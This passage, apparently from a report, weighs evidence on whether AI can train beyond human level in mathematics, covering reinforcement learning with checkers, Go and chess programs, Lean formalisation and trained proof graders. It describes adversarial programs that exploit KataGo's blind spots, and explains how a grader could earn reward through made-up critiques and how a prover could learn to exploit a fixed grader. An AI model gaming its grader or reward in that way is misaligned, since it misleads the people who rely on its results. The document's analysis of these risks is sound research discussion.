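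Translation has improved too. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes a model that turns descriptions of what a program should do into formal specifications. On a test of about 300 problems, reinforcement learning raised the share with at least one passing translation in 256 attempts from 85.7% to 96.3%. These were software problems that came with a way to check the translations. A system that invents its own mathematics problems would need to translate them correctly on the first try or have some other way to pick out a faithful translation. DeepMind's AlphaProof trained on mathematics problems that a machine had translated into Lean.

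One reader of Hilton's post thought that formalising proofs might be unnecessary. Mathematicians got better at proving things mostly by checking one another's informal proofs, and the reader saw no strong reason why models could not do the same, guessing that this was how they had achieved the Olympiad results of 2025. Hilton agreed that formalisation had probably not driven those results, but suspected that known answers or reference solutions had still been important, and nobody has those for problems beyond human ability. He also thought that machine learning is less robust than people are by default, though he was not confident that formalisation would work better. A robust way to check informal proofs might also work on software and other fairly checkable tasks, which would narrow the gap between mathematics and that work.

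### New ability or better reliability

A more basic objection is that this kind of training may not teach a model anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and problems with pictures. They gave each model many attempts at each problem and counted the problems it solved at least once. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the original models overtook them with enough attempts, often tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, the share solved within 128 attempts was about 9 percentage points higher for a 32-billion-parameter model than for its trained version. In another experiment, training raised single-attempt success from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts.

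A made-up example shows how both can happen. Before training, a model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time. Given 256 attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve all ten. After training, it solves six of them 90% of the time and never solves the other four. Training has raised its single-attempt score from 5% to 54% but reduced the number of problems it can solve from ten to six.

With so many attempts, a model might get right answers by luck, so Yue's team read the reasoning on the hardest school-level problems that each model had solved. The original model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25, and the trained model to 23 of 25. The team also found that training a model to copy a stronger model's worked solutions did let it solve problems it couldn't solve before. If checkers only make a model more reliable at things it could already do, the second premise is in doubt,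 because AI would have no way to get beyond what it had learned from people.

Chen and colleagues reply that the measure is biased against training. A model that gets one attempt in eight right will almost certainly succeed within 256, so more practice on that problem cannot improve its 256-attempt score, but it can make the model's solutions less varied and cause it to fail other problems. In their experiment, increasing training from 5 passes through the problems to 20 only raised single-attempt success on two harder tests from 37.3% to 37.7%, while success within 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The trained model solved some problems that the original model never had, but it failed a larger number that the original had solved.

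Other replies rely on longer training. Sun and colleagues recount that Liu and colleagues' ProRL (2025) found that prolonged reinforcement learning extended what a model could do on puzzles where it started out weak. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that a short run mostly taught a model to lay out its answers properly, but 2,000 further steps raised its accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, even when the marking ignored layout. In Tang and colleagues' much larger model, the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts rose early in training and then levelled off, while single-attempt success kept climbing. They concluded that models first discover new methods during training and then learn to use them reliably.

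A better supply of problems also helps. Cai and colleagues found problems at the edge of each model's ability, showed it a few worked solutions to them, and then applied reinforcement learning, repeating the process three times. Success within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 points across five small models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Of 538 cases in which a model had originally failed every attempt, 226 became solvable. Because a teacher provided the worked solutions, these gains cannot be attributed to the checker alone.

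Abdulsalam and colleagues trained their models without a teacher. On the two hardest levels of their letter puzzle, the original model solved nothing in 1,024 attempts at each problem, but after reinforcement learning it solved some within 16. It had learned to merge steps. If one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", a model can go straight from "bae" to "a". A larger language model learned similar shortcuts for simplifying logic circuits. After training, it solved 57 of 160 hard circuits within 16 attempts, whereas before it had rarely solved any in 1,024. However, these problems were hard because a full step-by-step solution would not fit within the length limit. Finding shorter routes is a real gain, but it doesn't show that the models learned mathematics that was new to them.

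Evidence from October and November 2026 has not settled whether training creates new ability. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 trained models with the models they started from, at eight attempts per problem. Under tight length limits, 82% of the change came from finishing more or fewer answers in time. Solving problems that the starting model always got wrong added at most 2.1 points. Of 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, about five held up on closer inspection, so the rest are poor evidence of new ability. But eight attempts are few, and these starting models had already learned from stronger ones. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) found that setting the first two tokens (word fragments) of a model's response can bring it close to the performance of its trained version, which is hard to explain if training built the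 ability from nothing.

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, also side with the sceptics, but their numbers are less clear-cut. Training a one-billion-parameter model raised its single-attempt success on school word problems from 58.0% to 61.3%, and its success within 256 attempts from 94.5% to 96.9%. They stress that the model could already solve nearly all the problems before training. By Yue's measure, though, the range of problems it could solve grew slightly. The *AuXSpec* results are clearer evidence of such growth: within 256 attempts, the model with reinforcement learning solved 33 problems that the model without it did not, and missed only one that the other solved. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found a smaller effect in models that use tools. On one type of task, the trained model did slightly worse with a single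 attempt, but its success rate within 64 attempts was 81%, compared with 77% for the model without that training.

The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities by improving small steps that a model can already do. The arithmetic makes this plausible. If a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it solves the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it solves the problem 35% of the time without having learned any new steps. Better reliability can therefore let a model solve much harder problems than it could at first, provided that it gets problems of the right difficulty as it improves.

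Reinforcement learning may be unable to invent a concept that was absent from the text a model first learned from. Tang and colleagues believe it cannot, but they offer no experiment that isolates this limit, and most of the other evidence comes from models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than theirs. Programs have also learned Go by playing against themselves, with no human games to draw on.

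## What game-playing programs show

Games are the oldest evidence for the second premise. Gerald Tesauro, who wrote an early backgammon program at IBM, explained in *Temporal difference learning and TD-Gammon* (1995) that games are appealing because a computer can easily simulate the board, apply the rules and work out who has won. Yet in most games, programs took decades to overtake the best players, so exact checking was not all that AI needed.

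### Forty years of computer chess

In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), Katja Grace dates the first beginner-level chess program to 1957. Forty years later IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but winning one match did not make it the stronger player overall. Grace therefore prefers to date superhuman chess to 2006, when a program called Rybka was rated 2902 and the best human rating was Kasparov's 2851. That makes about 49 years from beginner to superhuman, though she found no good source for the earliest ratings. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) gives about 38 years for checkers, ending in 1994, and its *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) gives more than 30 for Go, ending in 2017.

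Chess had perfect rules throughout, but programs lacked a way to choose a move without playing out every possible game. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives typical figures of 35 legal moves per position and 80 moves per game for chess, and 250 and 150 for Go. That makes roughly 35⁸⁰, or 10¹²³, possible games of chess and 250¹⁵⁰, or 10³⁶⁰, of Go.

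Chess programmers got around this in two ways. They wrote scoring formulas that award points for advantages such as extra pieces and a safe king, so that a program can look a few moves ahead, stop, and estimate who is winning. They also designed programs to skip branches that can't affect the choice of move. If a program already has a decent move and finds that one reply to another move wins the queen, it doesn't need to check the other replies to that move.

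Faster computers helped too. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* lists the top program of 1984, rated 1631 on a 4 MHz processor, and one that passed human level by 2005 on a 1,200 MHz processor. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* attributes 30–50% of the rating gains over roughly the past decade to computing power and the rest to better algorithms. Programs were already superhuman by then, so the split may have been different before they reached human level. An exact checker was not enough without search methods and the computing power to run them.

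### Learning Go with and without people

The chess approach failed in Go because nobody could write a good scoring formula, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026). The alternative was to learn one by *self-play*, in which a program plays against itself and learns from the results. Tesauro had already done this for backgammon in the early 1990s. *TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play* reports that his program started from random play and reached a strong intermediate level with no built-in knowledge. Once he added some hand-made descriptions of the board, it came extremely close to the level of the world's best players. Self-play took another two decades to reach a similar level in Go.

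DeepMind's AlphaGo learned from both human games and self-play. The team first trained a neural network to predict the next move in positions from 160,000 human games, which took three weeks on 50 graphics processors. The network predicted the move correctly 57% of the time. A day of reinforcement learning through self-play produced a version that beat the first in more than 80% of games. The team then spent a week training a second network to estimate who would win from a given position, as a scoring formula does in chess programs.

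During a game, AlphaGo used what it had learned to guide a *tree search*:

1. Starting from the current position, the program follows a line of possible moves. At each point it picks the move with the highest *Q* + *U*. *Q* is the average of its estimates so far of how well that move turns out. *U* is a bonus proportional to *P* / (1 + *N*), where *P* is the probability the first network gives the move and *N* is the number of times the search has tried it.
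2. When it reaches a new position, it estimates who will win from there.
3. It updates *Q* and *N* for every move along the line.
4. After many repetitions, it plays the move it has tried most often.

The bonus stops the search from trying only one move. Suppose the network gives one move a probability of 0.6 and another 0.1. After the search has tried the first move five times, that move's bonus is proportional to 0.6 / 6, or 0.1, the same as for the untried second move. If the first move has turned out badly, the search will now try the second.

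AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. In October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in a formal match, though he won two of five faster informal games. It later beat two of the world's best players, Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016 and Ke Jie 3–0 in 2017, according to course notes from the University of Alberta.

AlphaGo Zero dispensed with the human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a loop in which search and training improve each other. A single network suggests moves and estimates the winner. Search guided by that network usually finds a better move than the network's own first choice. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

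(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*

plus a small term that keeps its parameters from growing too large. Here *z* is the actual result of the game (+1 or −1) and *v* is the network's estimate of it. For each legal move, *p* is the network's probability and π is the share of attention the search gave it. The network therefore learns to predict the winner and to suggest at once what the search took 1,600 simulations to find. The next search starts from better suggestions and finds better moves still.

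During training, AlphaGo Zero's search gave it a recommended set of moves to copy at every position, and it also learned from the final result. This gave it much more to learn from than the reinforcement learning used on language models, where one reward often covers a whole solution. The search still mattered after training. The finished program had a rating of 5,185, but its network without search had a rating of only 3,055. A gap of 200 points means the stronger player wins about 75% of the time.

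The team also trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. The imitating network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day of training, so in Go, at least, copying people limited how well a program played.

AlphaZero then applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues gave it only the rules and trained a separate copy for each game (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017).

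| Program | Human games | Training | Match result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 160,000 | About a month in three stages | 5–0 against Fan Hui |
| AlphaGo Zero, short run | None | 3 days, 4.9 million games | 100–0 against the version that beat Lee Sedol |
| AlphaGo Zero, long run | None | 40 days, 29 million games | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 |
| AlphaZero, chess | None | Passed the champion program Stockfish in 4 hours | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses against Stockfish |
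| AlphaZero, shogi | None | Passed the champion program Elmo in under 2 hours | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
| AlphaZero, Go | None | Passed the version that beat Lee Sedol in 8 hours | 60–40 against the short-run AlphaGo Zero |

AlphaZero trained quickly partly because it used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate its games. Its four hours of chess training would have taken a single chip more than two years. But teaching the program each new game now took very little human effort. Stockfish, which depended on decades of work by chess experts, examined 70 million positions a second. AlphaZero examined only 80,000 but chose them better, and it lost no games in their match.

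### Superhuman programs that lose to a trick

These scores measure how well a program does against opponents who are trying to play well. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacking program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned by self-play much as AlphaZero did. The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could look up how the copy's network would respond to any position.

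In the first attack, KataGo passed when it evaluated its position as clearly won, the attacker passed too, and the game ended. KataGo lost because, under the computer rules it used, a few stray enemy stones were enough to stop its territory from counting. The researchers then prevented KataGo from passing too early and trained a new attacker, which lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and captured the whole ring. The new attacker won 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, after training with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% until just before it lost the ring.

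The attacker was a bad Go player and lost to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from its games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. More search helped KataGo, but it still lost to the attacker 72% of the time with 10 million steps of search per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware.

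KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. The original attacker stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues trained it further and it won 47% of games against the improved program. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three programs with stronger defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was a later KataGo with more of the same practice, the second had gone through nine rounds of attack and defence, and the third used a different network design. With 65,536 steps of search per move, they still lost 56%, 42% and 78% of their games respectively against new attackers.

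Each defence made attacks require more computation. One new attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round program at a low search setting, but only 4% when that program searched eight times as much. Defending against any attack that stayed the same took little computation. KataGo's developer, replying to a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary of this work, argued that most of the new attacks were variants of a single weakness, which can take an enormous number of forms. That makes the failure narrower than it appears from the list of attacks, but KataGo had not learned from thousands of examples to recognise a ring, which people can learn to do in a few minutes.

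KataGo is superhuman on average, in the sense that it would beat any professional who simply tried to play good Go, but it is not superhuman in every situation. This difference matters for Hilton's definition of vastly superhuman mathematics, because a system with a high average score could still fail on some problem that a student would find easy.

A gap of this kind does less harm in mathematics than in Go, because nobody chooses theorems to make a prover fail. If Lean checks the proofs, a failure means a missing proof rather than a false one. The Go results are more worrying for informal proofs graded by a model, because a prover training against a fixed grader is much like the attacker playing against a frozen KataGo. Improving the grader's average performance may not be enough to protect it.

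### Poker and StarCraft

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is partly the cause. A program that plays only against itself may never encounter the strategies that would expose its mistakes. Poker programs have used a different method. Because players cannot see each other's cards, a program that always bets on good hands and folds bad ones is predictable, so it has to bluff at the right rate. Libratus, built by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat top professionals at two-player no-limit poker in 2017.

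In its method, *counterfactual regret minimisation*, the program plays a huge number of hands against itself and records, for each decision, how much better each alternative would have done. This difference is called regret, and the program then chooses the alternatives with the most regret more often. In a two-player game, the average of its strategies approaches one that no opponent can beat in the long run. This is closer to being superhuman everywhere, but Wang and colleagues note that the method is hard to scale up to games with many possible situations. Poker is also a noisy test of skill. The rules settle who won a hand, but luck decides much of the result, so it takes many thousands of hands to show that one player is better.

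StarCraft II, a real-time war game in which each side sees only part of the map, has been harder. DeepMind's AlphaStar first imitated human games and then trained in a league of programs, some of which were there only to find weaknesses in the others. In 2019 it reached Grandmaster, the top level of the public ranking, above 99.8% of ranked players. The best professionals may still have been able to beat it, so it was not clearly superhuman. AI Impacts (2020) estimates that programs took about twenty years to get from beginner to high professional level. In all of those games, a computer could determine exactly who had won.

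### How far a theorem is like a game

The biggest difference between a game and a theorem is that a game has an opponent. AlphaGo Zero started by playing at random against itself, so one side still won and the program had wins to learn from. As it improved, so did its opponent. Two copies of the same program each win about half the time, so self-play automatically matches the difficulty to the program's skill. A theorem does not get easier for a beginner, so a prover that starts with no knowledge will prove nothing and have no successes to learn from.

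A Go player also has at most 361 points on which to place a stone. Someone writing a proof can introduce any definition, try any intermediate claim, or use a result from another part of mathematics, and the proof can take any number of steps. A tree search needs a short list of moves worth trying, and in mathematics something has to invent that list.

Go also differs from theorem proving in how an attempt ends. AlphaGo Zero's trainers stopped any game that went on too long and scored the board as it stood, but an unfinished proof can't be scored that way. If a prover stops after 150 steps, the statement may be false, or the proof may have been one step away. Researchers can make theorem proving more like a game by having one copy of a model try to prove a statement while another tries to disprove it. But a game of Go always has a winner, while on a hard problem both copies will usually fail.

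In other ways mathematics is easier. A winning plan in chess has to deal with every reply the opponent might make, while a prover needs to find only one argument that works. Language models are also trained on much of what people have written about mathematics. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human examples, but even random play in Go produces a winner, and a prover may need human examples to get its first few successes. DeepMind based AlphaProof's training method on AlphaZero's, but AlphaProof still needed a large stock of problems.

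Games mainly show forecasters that human ability is not a natural ceiling where the reward is exact. AlphaGo Zero learned standard corner sequences that professionals use and then came to choose new ones over them. Games also show that past progress can mislead forecasters. In 2015 people thought a professional-level Go program was at least a decade away, and two years later programs were beyond every human player. Hilton's remark that researchers needed relatively little effort to pass human level fits those two years well, but not the decades before them, when the rules were just as exact and nobody had a method that worked.

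Forecasts for mathematics should therefore depend on whether anyone has found a replacement for the opponent, meaning a steady supply of problems that a prover can sometimes solve, rather than on how many years chess or Go took. Games are even less useful for estimating how long the gap between mathematics and other work will last. AlphaZero's method worked in three games, but learning chess taught the program nothing about shogi, so DeepMind had to train another copy from scratch.

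## Two routes to machine proofs: proof checkers and ordinary language

People often confuse the claim that AI excels first in formal domains with the claim that it excels there by working in formal languages such as Lean. The first can be true without the second, just as a student can learn a subject with exact rules while writing every proof in English for a tutor to mark. The difference matters for forecasts because a model that has learned to find gaps in prose arguments might also find them in a marketing plan, which Lean cannot check.

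### Early provers

The formal route is as old as AI. In 1956 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw presented Logic Theorist, a program that went on to prove 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a famous attempt to derive mathematics from logic. Forty years later a program settled a question that had defeated mathematicians. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins had asked whether three equations were enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Two of them mean that the order and grouping of "or" make no difference. The third, with + for "or" and n for "not", is

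n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

This is easy to confirm in ordinary logic. The first inner part means "neither x nor y" and the second means "y but not x". Joining them with "or" gives "not x", and negating that gives x. The hard part was to show that anything obeying the three equations must also obey all the other laws of Boolean algebra. In 1996 EQP, a program William McCune wrote at Argonne National Laboratory, found a proof after about eight days of combining equations to make new ones.

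Successes like this were rare, although proof assistants had always checked proofs exactly. Asterisk's *Automating Math* notes that these programs have existed for nearly 40 years. One of them, Coq, dates from 1984, and mathematicians used it in 2005 to formalise a proof of the four colour theorem. But a proof assistant by itself only checks a proof that somebody else supplies.

Automatic provers did look for proofs, but they had no good way to choose the next step. If 20 steps look reasonable at each point and a proof takes 30 steps, there are 20³⁰, or about 10³⁹, sequences to try. EQP succeeded because the Robbins problem needed only a few kinds of step, applied to fairly short equations. Most proofs need something that isn't in the statement. Euclid multiplied the known primes together and added one to show that there is always another prime, and a program that only rearranges the symbols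 it starts with could take a very long time to find that step. These programs also didn't learn from their work, so EQP was no better at the next problem after spending eight days on the Robbins problem.

### GPT-f and AlphaProof

OpenAI's GPT-f, from 2020, used a language model to propose proof steps in Metamath, a very plain proof language. OpenAI trained the model on a lot of mathematical text and then on a library of formal proofs. Given a goal, the model generated several possible next steps, a checker rejected the invalid ones, and a search program chose which of the remaining goals to pursue. Because the model wrote its steps as text, it could introduce expressions that did not appear in the goal. GPT-f proved a little over half of a set of theorems held out from its training data.

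*Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022) describes OpenAI's next prover, which worked in Lean and learned to solve a variety of school contest problems, including two adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad. It learned by expert iteration, adding each new proof to its training data. But few contest problems existed in Lean, so the prover soon ran short of suitable problems to train on.

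Google DeepMind got around that shortage with AlphaProof. In *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe using a version of Google's Gemini model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. The model wrote many versions of each, about 80 million statements in all. Some translations were wrong, but a mistranslated problem is usually still a definite statement that a prover can try to prove or disprove.

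A second model did the proving. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes its task much like a board game. The position consists of the current goal and the facts proved so far, and a move is a *tactic*, a Lean command such as `rw`. A correct proof earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. The model trained by AlphaZero's method, but it didn't have to start from random moves as AlphaZero did, because it had already trained on mathematics, code and Lean. Unlike a move in Go, a single tactic can split a goal into several, and the model has to prove them all. Induction, for example, replaces one goal with two.

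This was still not enough for the hardest problems, which the model might never solve and so never learn from. For those, DeepMind used *test-time reinforcement learning*. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes how AlphaProof generated variants of the one problem it had to solve, then trained only on that problem and its variants. Suppose the problem is to show that n⁵ − n is divisible by 30 for every whole number n. Three variants might ask for divisibility by 2, by 3 and by 5. Each is easier than the original, and a prover that has learned to do all three has nearly finished, because a number divisible by 2, 3 and 5 is divisible by 30. The variants serve part of the purpose of an evenly matched opponent in Go, because they give the prover problems it can sometimes solve.

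At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. DeepMind's geometry program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth, and Google DeepMind (2024) announced that the two systems together had reached silver-medal standard. They had advantages over contestants, because people translated the problems into Lean for them and some solutions took up to three days. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Nature Asia (2025) reports that AlphaProof's developers also acknowledged that it has limits on other kinds of difficult problems.

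DeepMind applied this work to research problems with AlphaProof Nexus. In the first half of 2026, it used the system to settle nine of the problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, many of them about sums of whole numbers, along with some other open questions. The system wrote complete proofs in Lean, which shows that working formally can produce new mathematics.

### Formalising Fermat and the finite simple groups

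In September 2026 Anthropic used Lean on a much larger scale, when a team of its AI agents formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. People had already proved the theorem, and Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had been formalising a more modern proof of it. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, he explained that the agents had followed a 1995 exposition of Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor's original argument. The agents' work completed a list of 100 theorems that had served as a benchmark for formalisation for 20 years.

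Wiles's paper proving Fermat's Last Theorem is 129 pages long. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*, the Lean version is 13 million lines long, more than five times the length of Mathlib. The AI agents proved about 30,300 theorems and used about 29,500 of them, with only occasional high-level guidance from people.

iXBT's *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026) describes how Anthropic then repeated the exercise in 28.7 hours with 1,000 agents and almost no human help. The agents received 60 statements to prove (the final theorem and 59 intermediate results), a short outline of the argument, and the definitions and 47 lemmas from the earlier attempt. One agent led the other 999 and set up a shared database for handing out tasks in the first ten minutes.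 After about 27 minutes, the team had proved three statements. The leader then postponed 47 statements that looked too hard and put nearly all the agents on the remaining ten, which took about 70 minutes.

The hardest part was the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, which Wiles's argument depends on. One agent had put the chance of finishing it at under 1%. Near the end, the leader assigned about 750 agents to it, and they broke it into 2,418 tasks, nested up to ten levels deep. They finished after 28.4 hours, and Lean accepted the complete proof of Fermat's theorem 18 minutes later. The result was a seventh the length of the first version.

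Work like this would be hard to organise in prose. Suppose each of those 2,418 pieces had a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing an unnoticed error. The chance that every piece was sound would be 0.999²⁴¹⁸, or about 9%. With Lean, an agent could build on someone else's lemma as soon as the checker had accepted it, without rereading the proof.

The start-up Axiom Math formalised an even longer argument that autumn, the classification of finite simple groups, which are the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The proof was spread across a vast literature that no one person fully understood. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the company found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. In November, Harald Helfgott's proof that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes also received a formal check. The argument is more than 500 pages long and had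 been in doubt since 2013.

The two large formalisations weakened the main practical objection to training and working in Lean, though neither shows a machine finding a new argument. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, reported in May that only a limited range of mathematics could be written in Lean. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind told him that researchers could formalise only "a handful of problems" and needed natural language for the rest. That same month, Meta published formalisations of 26 textbooks that turned out to be full of errors. Six months later, Quanta Magazine wrote that it was only a matter of time before AI formalised all of human mathematics.

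### Olympiad proofs in prose

By then, models that worked in ordinary language had moved ahead in finding proofs. At the 2025 olympiad, a year after AlphaProof's silver, reasoning models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems in prose. *AI and Math State of the Art* gives both scores as 35 points out of 42, exactly the gold-medal threshold. Nobody had to translate the problems into Lean, and both companies reported that their models kept to the contest's time limits.

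Neither company published a full account of how it trained its model. Alexander Wei, who worked on OpenAI's model, attributed the result to general-purpose reinforcement learning and to letting the model think for longer, and denied that it depended on methods designed for the contest. DeepMind prepared its model more specifically. It trained a version of Gemini with reinforcement learning on theorem-proving and other multi-step problems, and gave it a collection of good worked solutions and general hints about olympiad questions. During the contest, the model could also pursue several lines of thought in parallel before choosing an answer.

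AI models also wrote mostly in prose in the first tests on research problems. In February 2026 a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to solve ten questions from specialists' unpublished work. AI models solved more than half, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Nearly all the solutions were in natural language, and Castelvecchi reports that entrants had verified only one in Lean. Three months later it was still unclear whether some of the others were correct. OpenAI concedes in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness on such problems is "hard to establish without expert review".

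### Training a model to grade proofs

A model learning to write prose proofs still needs a checker. Comparing final answers doesn't help with a question that begins "prove that", because everyone already knows where the proof has to end. The usual solution is to train another model as a grader. OpenAI and Google have published little about theirs, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described its method in detail when it released DeepSeekMath-V2 in November 2025:

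1. Mathematicians graded a collection of proofs that models had written. A complete proof got 1, a broadly sound one with small gaps got 0.5, and one with a serious error got 0.
2. A grader learned to write a critique of each proof and then give it a mark. It earned more when its mark was closer to the human one.
3. The grader could still earn full marks by giving a bad proof 0 for a reason it had made up. DeepSeek therefore trained a second grader to judge whether the faults in the critique were real, and made the first grader's reward depend on that too.
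4. A proof-writing model then trained on the grader's marks. It also had to mark its own proof. About three-quarters of its reward came from the quality of the proof and the rest from the accuracy of its self-assessment.

The last step changes what the model does when it is stuck. It gets almost no reward for presenting a wrong proof as complete, but about a quarter of the full reward if it correctly points out the hole in the same proof. It gets the most reward by finding and repairing the hole before it answers, so the training encourages it to reread its work.

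As the proof-writer improved, its mistakes became harder for people to spot. DeepSeek then ran the grader many times on each new proof, counted a fault only if repeated checks confirmed it, and used the resulting marks to train the grader further. In the final rounds, this automated marking replaced human marking completely. The finished model reached gold-medal level on the 2025 olympiad problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a notoriously hard contest for North American undergraduates. DeepSeek soon reused the data and the reward method in V3.2-Speciale, a more general reasoning model. Google's Aletheia, a multi-agent system for mathematical research, also includes a module that checks proofs written in prose.

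DeepSeek updated its grader during training so that the proof-writer could not learn to exploit a fixed version, which is an improvement on the frozen copy of KataGo that lost to a bad player. But retraining does not always prevent exploitation, since new attackers also beat the retrained versions of KataGo. A grader trained on its own marks could also grow more confident in a mistake it shares with the proof-writer. Castelvecchi found that language models still missed many errors in proofs and reported some that weren't there. Liam Price and Kevin Barreto, two young amateurs who have used ChatGPT on Erdős problems, feed each proposed solution back to the chatbot until it reports no more problems. That catches some mistakes, but a model may also stop reporting problems because it cannot detect the ones that remain.

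### The dispute over formal checking

Hilton and a reader of *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* had already disagreed about whether training a model beyond human level requires formal proof checking or whether robust graders of prose proofs would be enough. The reader pointed out that a model that can judge its own prose can also search in prose, without translating its arguments into a formal language, and so can try an enormous number of them while it works on a problem.

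Hilton conceded that informal checking can work in principle, but argued for Lean partly because it would be convenient. AI was already better than most mathematicians at using proof assistants, so he thought models would naturally come to use Lean as one more tool. On this view, a model might reason in prose and use Lean when a step needed checking.

The reader also thought that prose checking might spread to other work that is fairly easy to check. Hilton agreed about easily checked software, but thought most tasks in the economy were fuzzier. He thought businesses would reorganise work to suit AI, though perhaps more slowly than AI improved.

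### How many of the October results had Lean proofs

The best evidence on the first part of this dispute is a collection of papers that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. OpenAI had given an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems, and it published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI mentions Lean formalisations of "many of the proofs" and promises more.

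Published counts of these formalisations differ. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the 372 results had a complete Lean proof on 10 October, and Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* gives about the same figure. Quanta Magazine's figure is about a third. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) counted manuscripts instead of families and found that 162 of the 722, or 22%, had their main result checked in Lean.

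Two of these figures probably describe nearly the same proofs. 42% of 372 families is about 156, close to 162 manuscripts, so the percentages differ mainly because one total is almost twice the other. The figure of a third is harder to reconcile. It may date from the release, before OpenAI added more formalisations, or use a stricter definition of complete. By every figure, though, most of the results appeared without a Lean proof.

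The unformalised results have held up fairly well so far. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. In *New Math from OpenAI*, thezvi notes that the three came from a group without Lean proofs. He argues that the model's own checking must be quite good, since plenty of mathematicians would love to find a mistake. That inference is reasonable, but he made it within days of the release, and referees can take months to check a single long paper. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, quotes OpenAI's more cautious statement that some unformalised results "could have issues".

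A Lean proof didn't remove every doubt either. Leech and colleagues pointed out that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. They were less worried about the most famous result, a step towards the Riemann hypothesis, because its formal statement takes only nine lines and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function.

A rough calculation suggests how good the prose checking would have to be. Suppose one in 20 of the 372 results, or about 19, eventually turns out to be wrong, and that the model also wrote a wrong proof for every other problem it failed to solve, making about 3,650 wrong proofs in all. Whatever mixture of models and people chose the results for release then let through about 0.5% of the wrong proofs. If the model often offered no proof instead, there were fewer wrong proofs to catch, and the checking could have missed a larger share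 of them with the same result.

A 0.5% error rate in checking works well when almost one problem in ten yields a correct proof. If only one attempt in 10,000 were correct, the same checking would accept about 50 wrong proofs for every right one. Correct proofs could be that rare at first in training far beyond human level, which is the strongest reason to think Hilton may yet be right about such training. The October results show only that prose was good enough at a level where the model was already succeeding fairly often.

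### Discovery, training and checking afterwards

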